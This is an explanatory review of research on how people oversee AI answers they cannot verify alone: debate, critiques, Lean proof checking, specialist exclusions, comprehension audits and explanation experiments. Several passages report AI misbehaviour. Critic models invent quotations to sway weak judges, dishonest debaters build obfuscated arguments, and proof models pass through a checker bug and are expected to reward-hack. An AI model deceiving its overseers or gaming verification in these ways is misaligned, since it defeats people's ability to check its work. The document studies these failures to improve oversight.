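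This exceeds debate's 70.1% when *p* is above about 0.70. If the consultant were right 90% of the time and judges responded as before, accuracy would be 79%. An AI that argues for its own best answer may well be right that often on ordinary questions, so a single rationale could lead to more correct decisions overall. Debate protects people when the AI is wrong. Judges with a consultant were right only 37.4% of the time in those cases, which matter most if the AI might be trying to mislead people.

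Neither study used questions beyond human ability. The claims were hard because they were unfamiliar or disputed, and someone with a search engine could have settled many of them. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements, which no expert checked, and describe the task as structurally simple. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters reference sources to cite, so judges may again have benefited from facts they had not seen.

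### When the opponent knows more than the judge

Programming and logic puzzles come closer to tasks that a judge can't solve. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one copy of a strong model proposed a solution and another acted as critic. The critic could agree with the solution or dispute it, so neither copy had to defend something it thought was false. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic. This is a fairer baseline than a consultant who must argue for the wrong answer half the time.

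The table shows how many problems each model solved alone and how much debate improved the judge's score. The score (macro-F1) gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over no critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 points |
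| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 points |

The result for Gemini 3 Flash is good evidence that a judge can assess what it can't solve. The model solved only one puzzle in eight, yet a critic made it considerably better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before, so they did not simply become harder to convince.

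Being better than the judge at solving problems was not enough to make a critic helpful. Qwen3.5-35B's solve rate on the coding problems was 13 points higher than Qwen3-4B's, but it still could not help the smaller model. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked much less once a critic had responded. Both conditions were missing in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. It also covered only five pairs.

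A superhuman system would presumably meet the condition on the critic when the judge is a person. The condition on the judge is less certain to be met, because it requires objections that a person can check. In these tasks, the objections often were checkable. A critic could name an input on which a program fails, or point to an example in a logic puzzle that the proposed rule does not fit. Objections to a medical diagnosis or an economic forecast seldom take this form, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to such fields.

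### Critiques without a debate

Elasky and colleagues also removed the later rounds, in which the two sides replied to each other, and the judges did about as well. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. This suggests a simpler arrangement in which one AI system writes a critique of another's answer and the overseer reads both.

Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) had already tested such critiques on human evaluators. As Elasky and colleagues recount, the critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by AI. A critique makes checking easier because the overseer can turn straight to the line with the alleged mistake. But the models also described problems that did not exist, and nobody was there to dispute them. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced answers that were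 harder to criticise, so better critiques do not guarantee that overseers will keep up.

A critique gives an overseer only the case against an answer, just as a rationale gives only the case for it. Irving and colleagues treat critiques as one step in a longer series, since a critique can itself contain a flaw that needs pointing out. Whether the further steps are worthwhile probably depends on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues trained debaters using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. They weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning first and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Extra rounds helped more with this judge than with the normal one. The critic often invented quotations from the other side's answer, or falsely claimed that the other side had misread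 the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the other side reply at least gives it a chance to correct such claims.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The most serious theoretical objection came from researchers trying to make debate work. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran between people, mostly about physics questions with surprising answers. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics. When debaters exploited ambiguous wording, for example, the rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater that had not seen the rest of the debate and so could not adjust its meaning to fit. But they had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

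A debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater says that it has smaller factors and cites a reliable test. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and divides the claim into two parts: there is no factor below some number *X*, and there is none above it. At least one part must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. A debater who could always tell which part to dispute could keep narrowing the range until they found the factors, and nobody has managed to factor this number.

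Suppose an argument has a thousand steps and one of them is false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the false one. A judge who checks a step at random will almost certainly find it sound. An honest argument with a thousand true steps looks much the same, and a dishonest opponent can raise the same vague doubt about it. Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge could probably see through the RSA example, because proving that a test works is much easier than finding the factors. But in their physics debates, they found no reliable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

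They concluded that debate can support long arguments only if the debaters could find a flaw by searching, or if the argument would survive a few flaws. These conditions exclude much of what experts know. A doctor may be right to be 90% sure of a diagnosis because of experience with thousands of patients, but unable to break that confidence down into steps a layperson could check. The gap between what a system knows and what people could check would presumably be wider for a superhuman system.

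Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offer an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, divides a problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how probable each claim is and does not have to identify the false one. The prover then challenges one of the probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the RSA example, the estimator could state that it can't determine which half contains a factor. The prover can't determine this either, so it can't identify which estimate to attack. A debater therefore no longer gains an advantage by making an argument that confuses both sides.

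A drawback of the method is that honest provers need arguments that survive small errors in the estimates. Suppose an argument has a thousand steps, all true and all necessary, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%. If it treats the steps as independent, the probability that they all hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A sound argument then fails because the estimator is off by a tenth of a percentage point on each step. The method therefore makes it harder to win with a false argument but may leave some true answers without a convincing defence. The evidence for it is also a mathematical result about idealised debaters, which doesn't show that people could judge such debates well.

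### Judges who make mistakes

The theory also assumes a judge who assesses the final statement correctly, while real judges have prior beliefs and respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Changes in how one side presented its case, such as extra length or jargon, moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 points, whether or not it was right.

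Supporters of debate can reply that these effects do not favour lies, because honest debaters may use the same style. But the effects still weaken the link between telling the truth and winning, which training depends on. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that, for some learning problems, each wrong verdict can cause several mistakes in what the debaters learn. A small error rate among judges could then produce a much larger one in the trained system.

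Using several judges is one possible remedy. When Carro and colleagues put participants into groups of three and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate added nothing. Voting cancels out mistakes that people make independently, but it can't correct a false belief that most of them share. In groups where most members had started with a false belief, only 44% of the verdicts were right after the debate.

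## The view that the hardest tasks need evidence other than explanations

Every debate ends with a person judging a statement, but on the hardest tasks there may be no statement a person can judge. Some researchers therefore look for evidence that overseers can use without following an explanation. For example, most patients can't follow the biochemistry of a drug, but they can rely on a trial in which people who took it recovered more often than people who didn't. For AI systems, such evidence could come from proofs that a computer checks, specialists who know part of the answer, or tests of the overseers.

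### Proofs checked by computer

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write theorems and their proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The proof works as a certificate, like a colouring of a graph, but a computer checks it, so nobody has to read it.

In November 2026, an OpenAI model used such a proof to settle a well-known question in geometry. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, called facets, in any number of dimensions, such as a square or a cube. Its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are farthest apart. In 1957 the mathematician Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of facets minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six facets and three dimensions, so its limit is three, which is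 also its diameter. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only about 5% over the limit. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that some polynomial in the numbers of facets and dimensions always limits the diameter. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it.

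The OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by constructing polytopes whose diameter grows faster than any polynomial. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Lean has checked the disproof and its main bounds. Nobody could confirm the result by inspecting one of the polytopes, because even the smallest has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, a number with about ten billion billion digits, according to an AI system's estimate reported by Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Huiberts, who works on the geometry of optimisation, had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

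### What people still have to check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. If the formal definition of an edge left some edges out, corners would seem farther apart than they are, and the theorem would not apply to real polytopes. Someone who knows the field therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. For the Hirsch conjecture, this is far less work than reading the proof, because the conjecture takes only a sentence or two to state.

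Mistakes in formal statements are common, at least in collections of test problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on about 10,000 Lean problems from five benchmarks and their later versions. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a computer could prove that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These counts include repeats, because some problems appear in several versions. The table gives three kinds of mistake the paper describes.

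| Intended meaning | Lean version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prove an inequality and find when its two sides are equal | The inequality alone | A proof solves half the problem |
| *N* is the smallest period | No number below *N* is a period, but 0 always counts as one | No *N* qualifies, so the theorem is true but empty |
| Ordinary subtraction, in which 2 − 3 = −1 | Subtraction of natural numbers, in which 2 − 3 = 0 | The theorem may be about different quantities |

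AI systems can't yet be relied on to catch these mistakes. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of the theory of machine learning, the AI writing the proofs missed three false statements in several rounds of review. A person found them by constructing counterexamples. The AI's repeated failure to complete the proofs had been a warning sign. There would be no such sign if a statement were true but not what people meant.

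*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that helps people compare a paper with its Lean version by using a language model to judge how much of each claim the Lean code covers. In a test on 98 items from three projects, one model rated some partly formalised claims as more complete than they were. The paper recommends that a person confirm any claim the tool marks as formalised before relying on it.

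The checking software can also have faults. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success when the kernel had not verified the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, had passed because of it. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, but the researchers expect models trained to get proofs accepted to exploit any loophole that earns them a reward. They recommend stricter checking, including a separate program that limits which axioms and commands a proof may use.

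### Accepting a theorem without understanding it

When Lean accepts a formal proof, the written proof that usually accompanies it can still be wrong, though readers may assume that the check covers both. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They took the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and wrote a false proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². (At *x* = 0 this gives −1, while the expression equals 1.) When they asked ChatGPT-6 to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result, which verified the theorem but left the error in the written proof.

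Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written proof requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They claim only that Lean has not checked the written argument, not that the argument is wrong. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate or learn from the written proof why the theorem is true, but not to an overseer who only has to accept or reject the theorem.

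Many mathematicians do want to learn why a result is true. A Fortune article (2026) quotes a description of understanding as making a result "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. According to Kalai, the mathematician Jesús De Loera began planning an online seminar after OpenAI's disproof of the Hirsch conjecture, to study it and related results.

Others rewrite AI proofs until people can follow them. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, which would have disrupted the expected pattern of the prime numbers, do not exist. A month later, Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported that mathematicians had posted ever simpler versions. Ben Green of Oxford found one in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, used AI to shorten the proof to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another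 version, generally asks an AI to explain the main ideas of an AI paper rather than reading it directly, and then tries to fill in the details himself.

In this arrangement, people use explanations only after a result has been verified. A persuasive but wrong explanation can still waste their time or teach them something false, but it can't lead them to accept a false theorem, because they don't rely on it to decide whether the theorem is true. Explanations are then useful for teaching, much as researchers have tried to teach human experts what a machine knows.

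Proof checking does not yet cover everything, even in mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of papers by an internal OpenAI model, quotes the company's warning that some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues". Outside mathematics and software, few questions have a formal statement. A diagnosis, for example, can be right or wrong, but a computer has no axioms from which to prove it.

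### Estimating accuracy from answers that experts can rule out

People who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out some answers. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but be sure that the problem is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to estimate how often an AI is right when nobody can supply all the correct answers.

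Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, exactly one of them right, and a specialist for each option. For each question, the researchers choose a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is the answer. A "yes" identifies the right answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong option. Because the choice is random, the option ruled out is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones.

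The AI's accuracy can be estimated from the "no" replies alone. Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, as before, and let *q* be how often the AI picked the option that the specialist ruled out. The AI can have picked that option only if it was wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out the same one is 1/(*K* − 1). So

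*q* = (1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1), and therefore *p* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

If there are *K* = 5 options and the AI picks the excluded one 5% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8. Yin and colleagues count how often the AI avoids the excluded option, which here is 95%. Their formula, (*K* − 1) × 0.95 − (*K* − 2), also gives 4 × 0.95 − 3 = 0.8.

Ruling out an option provides less information than giving the answer, so the method needs more questions. Yin and colleagues show that it needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*p* times as many for an equally precise estimate. With five options and an AI that is right 80% of the time, 475 exclusions give the same margin of error as 100 full answers, about 8 points. With 20 options, the method would need 2,350 exclusions.

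The formula relies on choosing the specialist at random. If experts could choose which option to rule out, they would probably choose the least plausible one, which the AI would seldom pick. An AI that was right 80% of the time but never picked the excluded option would appear perfect.

The specialists must also be right. In the same example, suppose the specialist responsible for the right answer mistakenly rejects it one time in ten, whether or not the AI chose it. The AI then picks the excluded option about 6.8% of the time, and the estimate falls from 80% to about 73%. If specialists instead share the AI's mistaken beliefs and confirm its wrong answers, the estimate will be too high. They must also give a definite answer on every question, because if they skip the ones they find hard, the estimate applies only to the rest.

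Yin and colleagues tested the method on standard language model benchmarks, including questions from finance and medicine. They also used the estimate in place of true accuracy to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents improved. Developers could therefore use partial knowledge to train a system as well as evaluate it.

However, an overseer usually has to decide about one answer, and a single exclusion doesn't help much with that. With five options, it exposes a wrong answer only one time in four. If the AI's answer isn't the one excluded, the probability that it is right rises only from 80% to 84%. Asking all five specialists would settle whether the answer is right, but on a task beyond human ability, some of them probably couldn't answer reliably. The method also needs a list of options that includes the right one. A doctor may have such a list for a diagnosis, but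 a programmer reviewing a new design does not.

### Testing whether overseers understand the work

A third proposal is to examine the overseers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) is about AI companies whose own research increasingly depends on AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of this work to overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece is too difficult for an expert. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

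In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. It is called at short notice so that the team can't fill gaps in its knowledge beforehand. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. No one has to know everything, but at least one member must be able to explain each important aspect. The auditors also look for evidence that the team already understood the work when it approved it.

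If a team fails, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work until the team has fixed the failure. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would face no penalty, since Bodkin and colleagues want people to be open about what they don't understand.

The company would audit only a random sample of its research. If a share *f* of the work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The table shows how many audits are needed for a given chance of finding a failure.

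| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A few audits each quarter could reveal that understanding had broken down widely, but they would probably miss a single dangerous piece of work. Auditors could improve their chances of catching it by choosing work that shows signs of poor review.

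Passing an audit doesn't show that the work is correct, because people can understand a design thoroughly and still overlook its flaw. The team may also have learned about the design from an AI's explanations, and if the auditors used the same AI to prepare, an explanation that misled the team could mislead them too. Audits also don't require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can yet do so reliably.

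Audits, unlike proof checkers, don't let people accept work they can't follow. A team that released the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture without being able to explain it would fail its audit, even though the disproof is correct. If AI research went beyond what any person could understand, every team would fail, and the company would have to stop the research or abandon the rule. This would protect people from errors that nobody can detect, but it would also mean rejecting sound work along with the unsound. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm accepting unsound work would do. A company whose competitors don't hold audits would also be under pressure to lower its standard.

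### Work that nobody can check quickly

The main objection to relying on such evidence is that it is unavailable for much of the most important work. A decision about which AI safety research to fund has no formal statement for Lean to check and no list of options known to include the best one. Its results may take years to appear. An audit could show that the decision-makers understood the proposals, but not that they chose well.

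Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well AI models judge work of this kind. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, then revised their scores after discussing the proposals with a partner. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to identify which proposal in each pair a researcher preferred.

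The researchers themselves often disagreed. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Baig et al. found that agreement after discussion was 49% overall. It was 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence, but fewer than a fifth of those comparisons involved strong confidence.

Baig and colleagues got clearer cases by keeping only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that another experienced researcher would favor the same proposal in 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so in 60%, narrowly better than chance. The other models agreed as little as about 41% of the time, and none was clearly better than chance.

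Some of the models' errors were superficial. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When that question was removed, they did 17 points better on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

The researchers might have scored higher with more time. The schedule allowed each of them about six minutes to assess a proposal and four to discuss it, far less than a funder would spend on a serious application. Models may also get better at judging proposals, since Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

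TASTE also measures only agreement with researchers' preferences, because nobody knows which of the proposals would have produced the best research. A superhuman judge of research that disagreed with the researchers could therefore get the same low score as a model with poor judgment. For current models, the biases make poor judgment the more likely explanation for disagreement.

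## Whether the difficulty lies in finding an answer or in choosing between answers

In the maze studies, highlighted paths reduced overreliance when the mazes were hardest, but not measurably when they were easiest. In the biography study, highlighted words seemed to reduce it on the easiest decisions but not on the hardest. In both, people accepted more wrong answers as tasks got harder, so the results differ only in the difficulty at which explanations helped. The most likely reason is that the studies made their tasks hard in different ways.

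Vasconcelos and colleagues varied complexity-based difficulty. A 50-by-50 maze takes much longer to solve than a 10-by-10 one, but it has only one true exit, which anyone patient enough can find. Zhang and colleagues varied decision difficulty. The biographies in their study were all short, and rereading one would not reveal whether the founder of a children's centre was a teacher or a psychologist. Zhang and colleagues compare this to medical imaging, where scans are equally complex but some diagnoses are less clear.

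Researchers don't always distinguish task difficulty from task complexity. For example, Raees and Papangelis list task difficulty among the factors that make people's reliance on AI less appropriate, but discuss it under the heading of task complexity.

### Effort to solve and effort to check

The two results are consistent if an explanation's value depends on how hard it is to check. As a maze grows, solving it gets much harder, but following a highlighted path gets only a little harder. As a biography becomes less clear, checking gets harder along with solving, because even with highlights the reader still has to choose between the professions.

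The table sorts some examples by both kinds of effort. Effort to solve means what a person would need to reach the right answer reliably without help. It counts as high if no amount of looking is enough.

| | Checking is much easier than solving | Checking is about as hard as solving |
|---|---|---|
| **Solving takes little effort** | A small maze with a highlighted path | A film review with highlighted phrases |
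| **Solving takes great effort** | A large maze with a highlighted path; a large number with its factors | An unclear medical image with a heatmap; a long-range forecast with a rationale |

Finding an answer can take far more work than checking it, as factoring shows. To factor 8,051 by hand, one can divide it by each prime in turn until reaching 83, the 23rd prime and the first that divides it evenly. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. If both factors were ten-digit primes, the search could take hundreds of millions of divisions, while the check would still be one long multiplication.

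An overseer given a film review with highlights still has to read the full text, and reading it is the entire task. Stanford HAI's article suggests that explanations made no difference in such experiments because people could just as easily do the task themselves. On an unclear scan, a heatmap marks the shadow that influenced the AI, but the doctor still has to decide whether the shadow is a tumour. The rationale for an economic forecast may be sensible, but nobody can confirm the forecast until the date it predicts for.

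A task's place in the table also depends on the explanation. A large maze with written directions, for example, belongs with the unclear scan. An earlier scan of the same patient might make the new one much easier to judge.

This account of the two studies is plausible but unproven, because they differed in other ways too. Only the maze participants practised with feedback, and only they saw explanations that were visibly faulty whenever the AI was wrong. The studies' results on easy tasks may not conflict, because the maze estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit and the benefit on easy biographies was not statistically significant on its own.

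### What each view predicts

The rival views differ most on tasks that take great effort to solve but little to check.

| Task and explanation | If cheap checking is what counts | If people can check only what they could nearly answer | If explanations mostly persuade | Closest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, highlighted path | Little gain | Small gain | Little change | No observable effect |
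| Film review, highlighted phrases | Little gain | Small gain | Little change | No significant gain on beer and book reviews |
| Large maze, highlighted path | Large gain | No gain | No clear prediction | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
| Large number, its factors | Large gain | No gain | No clear prediction | No known study |
| Unclear medical image, heatmap | No gain | No gain, perhaps harm | More right and wrong answers accepted | No help from highlights on unclear biographies |
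| Long-range forecast, rationale | No gain | No gain, perhaps harm | More right and wrong answers accepted | No known study |

The large mazes count against the strict view that people can check only what they could nearly answer. Zhang and colleagues accept that explanations can help with mazes, so they don't hold that strict view. Sceptics make no clear prediction about large mazes or factors because their claim is about overseers who can't verify the answer.

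Supporters of debate would expect opposing arguments to help most when an ordinary explanation is as hard to check as the task itself. However, objections to a diagnosis or a forecast are rarely easy to check either. Researchers who favour other kinds of evidence would not rely on explanations at all for such tasks.

There is the least evidence on forecasting tasks. In the experiment on predicting whether defendants would reoffend within two years, two of four kinds of explanation helped slightly. Fok and Weld list Biran and McKeown's experiment on predicting stock prices among those in which explanations improved people's decisions but did not make them more accurate than the AI alone, so people may just have followed the AI more often. *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (2024) used a college admissions forecast at two levels of difficulty, but it tested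 ways of displaying the model's uncertainty, not explanations. People's reliance on the model depended on both the difficulty and the uncertainty.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen and colleagues came closest to testing different kinds of hard task within one research programme. They ran three experiments with university students in science and technology, who earned 10 shekels for each right answer. Two used visual puzzles in which students picked the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. The other used logic questions from the American law-school admission test.

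In the first puzzle experiment, students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. The answer raised their accuracy by about 13 points. The explanation didn't raise it further, though it increased their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanation didn't help them catch errors either. In the 206 trials analysed in detail, accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when the AI was right.

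When students' first answer conflicted with the AI's, they switched 81.8% of the time if their confidence was at the lowest level and 35.9% if it was at the highest. They had already committed themselves twice before the explanation appeared, which may have reduced its effect.

The second puzzle experiment avoided this problem by showing everything at once. Five groups of 20 students were each given ten difficult puzzles, and the AI was right on six of the ten. Students without AI got 24.6% right, while the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Scores did not differ significantly between students who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw a rationale, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option.

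The law-school experiment had four groups of 20, and the AI was again right on six questions out of ten. The table compares the two tasks. The 57.0% accuracy can be calculated from the two figures beside it.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Rationale from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
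| Visual puzzles | Probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law-school questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law-school questions | Rationale from ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law-school questions | Rationale by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law-school questions | Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Even with ChatGPT-5's rationales, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors, 42 out of 80.

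Cohen and colleagues suggest that written rationales suited the law-school questions better than the visual puzzles. Students had to translate a puzzle rationale back into shapes to use it, whereas the law-school questions and their rationales were both text. The puzzle rationales thus resemble the written directions beside a maze, which didn't help either. On this reading, both tasks were hard, and rationales helped only where they were easy to check. But the researchers didn't measure how much effort checking took.

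The rationales also differed in how many options they covered, which matters when several answers look plausible. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the best option in three or four lines. For the law-school questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options and showed its output unedited. Students therefore probably saw a case for or against every option, including the right one when the AI had chosen another. Seeing these cases could help them choose between answers, whatever the medium.

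Several other differences make the comparison hard to interpret:

- ChatGPT-5 was newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and may simply have written better explanations. Both are well behind current models.
- In the second puzzle experiment, the researchers picked puzzles separately for each group so that the AI would be right on exactly six, which means that the groups did not all face the same puzzles.
- Each group made only 80 judgments of wrong answers. The 20-point rise in corrected errors with ChatGPT-5's rationales has a margin of error of about 15 points, and more if some students were much better than others. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, which may be a copying mistake.
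- No group answered the law-school questions without AI, so nobody knows which task was harder for these students.

Because of the last gap, the two tasks can't be placed on a common scale of difficulty. But the experiments show that explanations can help a great deal on one difficult task and have no measurable benefit on another.

### Whether the worth of explanations peaks in the middle

If the common claim is right, explanations become more valuable as tasks get harder, up to a single peak, and then less valuable. As a simple model, suppose an overseer will spend at most five minutes on an answer, and checking the explanation takes a tenth as long as solving the task. The overseer can solve tasks that take less than 5 minutes without help. Tasks that take between 5 and 50 minutes are too long for the overseer to solve, but their explanations can be checked in time. For longer tasks, the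 overseer can do neither. More generally, if checking is *k* times as fast as solving, explanations help on tasks that take between 5 and 5*k* minutes to solve.

| Speed of checking compared with solving | Tasks on which the explanation helps |
|---|---|
| The same | None |
| 10 times as fast | Those that take 5 to 50 minutes to solve |
| 1,000 times as fast | Those that take 5 minutes to 83 hours to solve |

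The model does produce a middle range, but its upper end depends on the explanation. With factoring, checking gains a bigger advantage as the number grows, so an explanation stays useful far beyond what anyone could solve by hand. With highlights on an unclear biography, checking is no faster than deciding, so there is no range in which they help. (The model can't account for the apparent benefit on easy biographies, where people may have needed help to resist the AI's suggestion.)

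None of the experiments establishes a single curve relating task difficulty to the worth of explanations. The maze studies found that explanations were worth more on harder mazes, but they used only mazes people could still solve, so they couldn't show whether that worth falls beyond that point. The biography study found only a fall, if it found any change. Cohen and colleagues selected hard items for both tasks and had no easy versions for comparison. The exam study covered the whole range of difficulty. Its rationales helped most on problems people thought they might solve, and its summaries helped most on problems people could not solve, but the groups were too small to tell whether either pattern was real.

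The common claim may therefore hold for a particular kind of explanation on a particular kind of task. A safer general rule is that explanations help when the overseer will spend enough effort to check an answer but not enough to solve the task. That rule fits most of these results, though only the maze studies were designed to test it.

### An experiment that varies both kinds of difficulty

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, varied two similar properties, complexity and uncertainty, while 258 people planned trips with help from an AI system. Complexity had three levels, set by the number of constraints on the trip. To vary uncertainty, they gave some people full information and had others plan for the future with incomplete information. With incomplete information, people relied on the AI too much at medium complexity, but at high complexity they became better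 at judging when to rely on it. The effect of complexity depended on uncertainty, so an experiment that varies only one of them may mislead.

However, the researchers did not vary explanations. Uncertainty also differs from decision difficulty. If a loaded die lands on six 60% of the time, the next roll is uncertain but the best bet is obvious. *Living in the Age of AI* (Salimzadeh, 2024), the thesis that includes the study, separates complexity, a property of the task, from difficulty, which depends on a person's abilities and experience. An experiment should therefore measure how hard its tasks are for its participants.

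Experimenters could use mazes to vary complexity and decision difficulty separately. To add decision difficulty, they could smudge parts of a maze so that nobody could see whether a wall had a gap, however long they looked. The experimenters would still know the true layout. They could then use four kinds of maze: small and clear, large and clear, small and smudged, and large and smudged. Smudging would work better than Fok and Weld's untested question of which of three exits is nearest. Even if the routes were almost equal in length, a patient person could count the squares, so that question would mostly add complexity.

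In a pilot, researchers would adjust the smudges until people without AI solved small smudged mazes as often as large clear ones. In the main experiment, participants would see the AI's answer either alone, with a highlighted path, or with written directions. The AI should be right half the time, so that persuading participants to accept its answers could not by itself raise their accuracy. Some of its right answers should come with faulty paths, as happens with real systems. Researchers would time other participants as they solved each maze and checked each path.

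If an explanation's worth depends only on how hard the task is, highlighted paths should help equally on small smudged mazes and large clear ones, because people find them equally hard. If the effort of checking matters, the paths should help on the large clear mazes but do little on the smudged ones, because a path drawn through a smudge doesn't prove that the route is open. If sceptics are right, paths through smudges should make people accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

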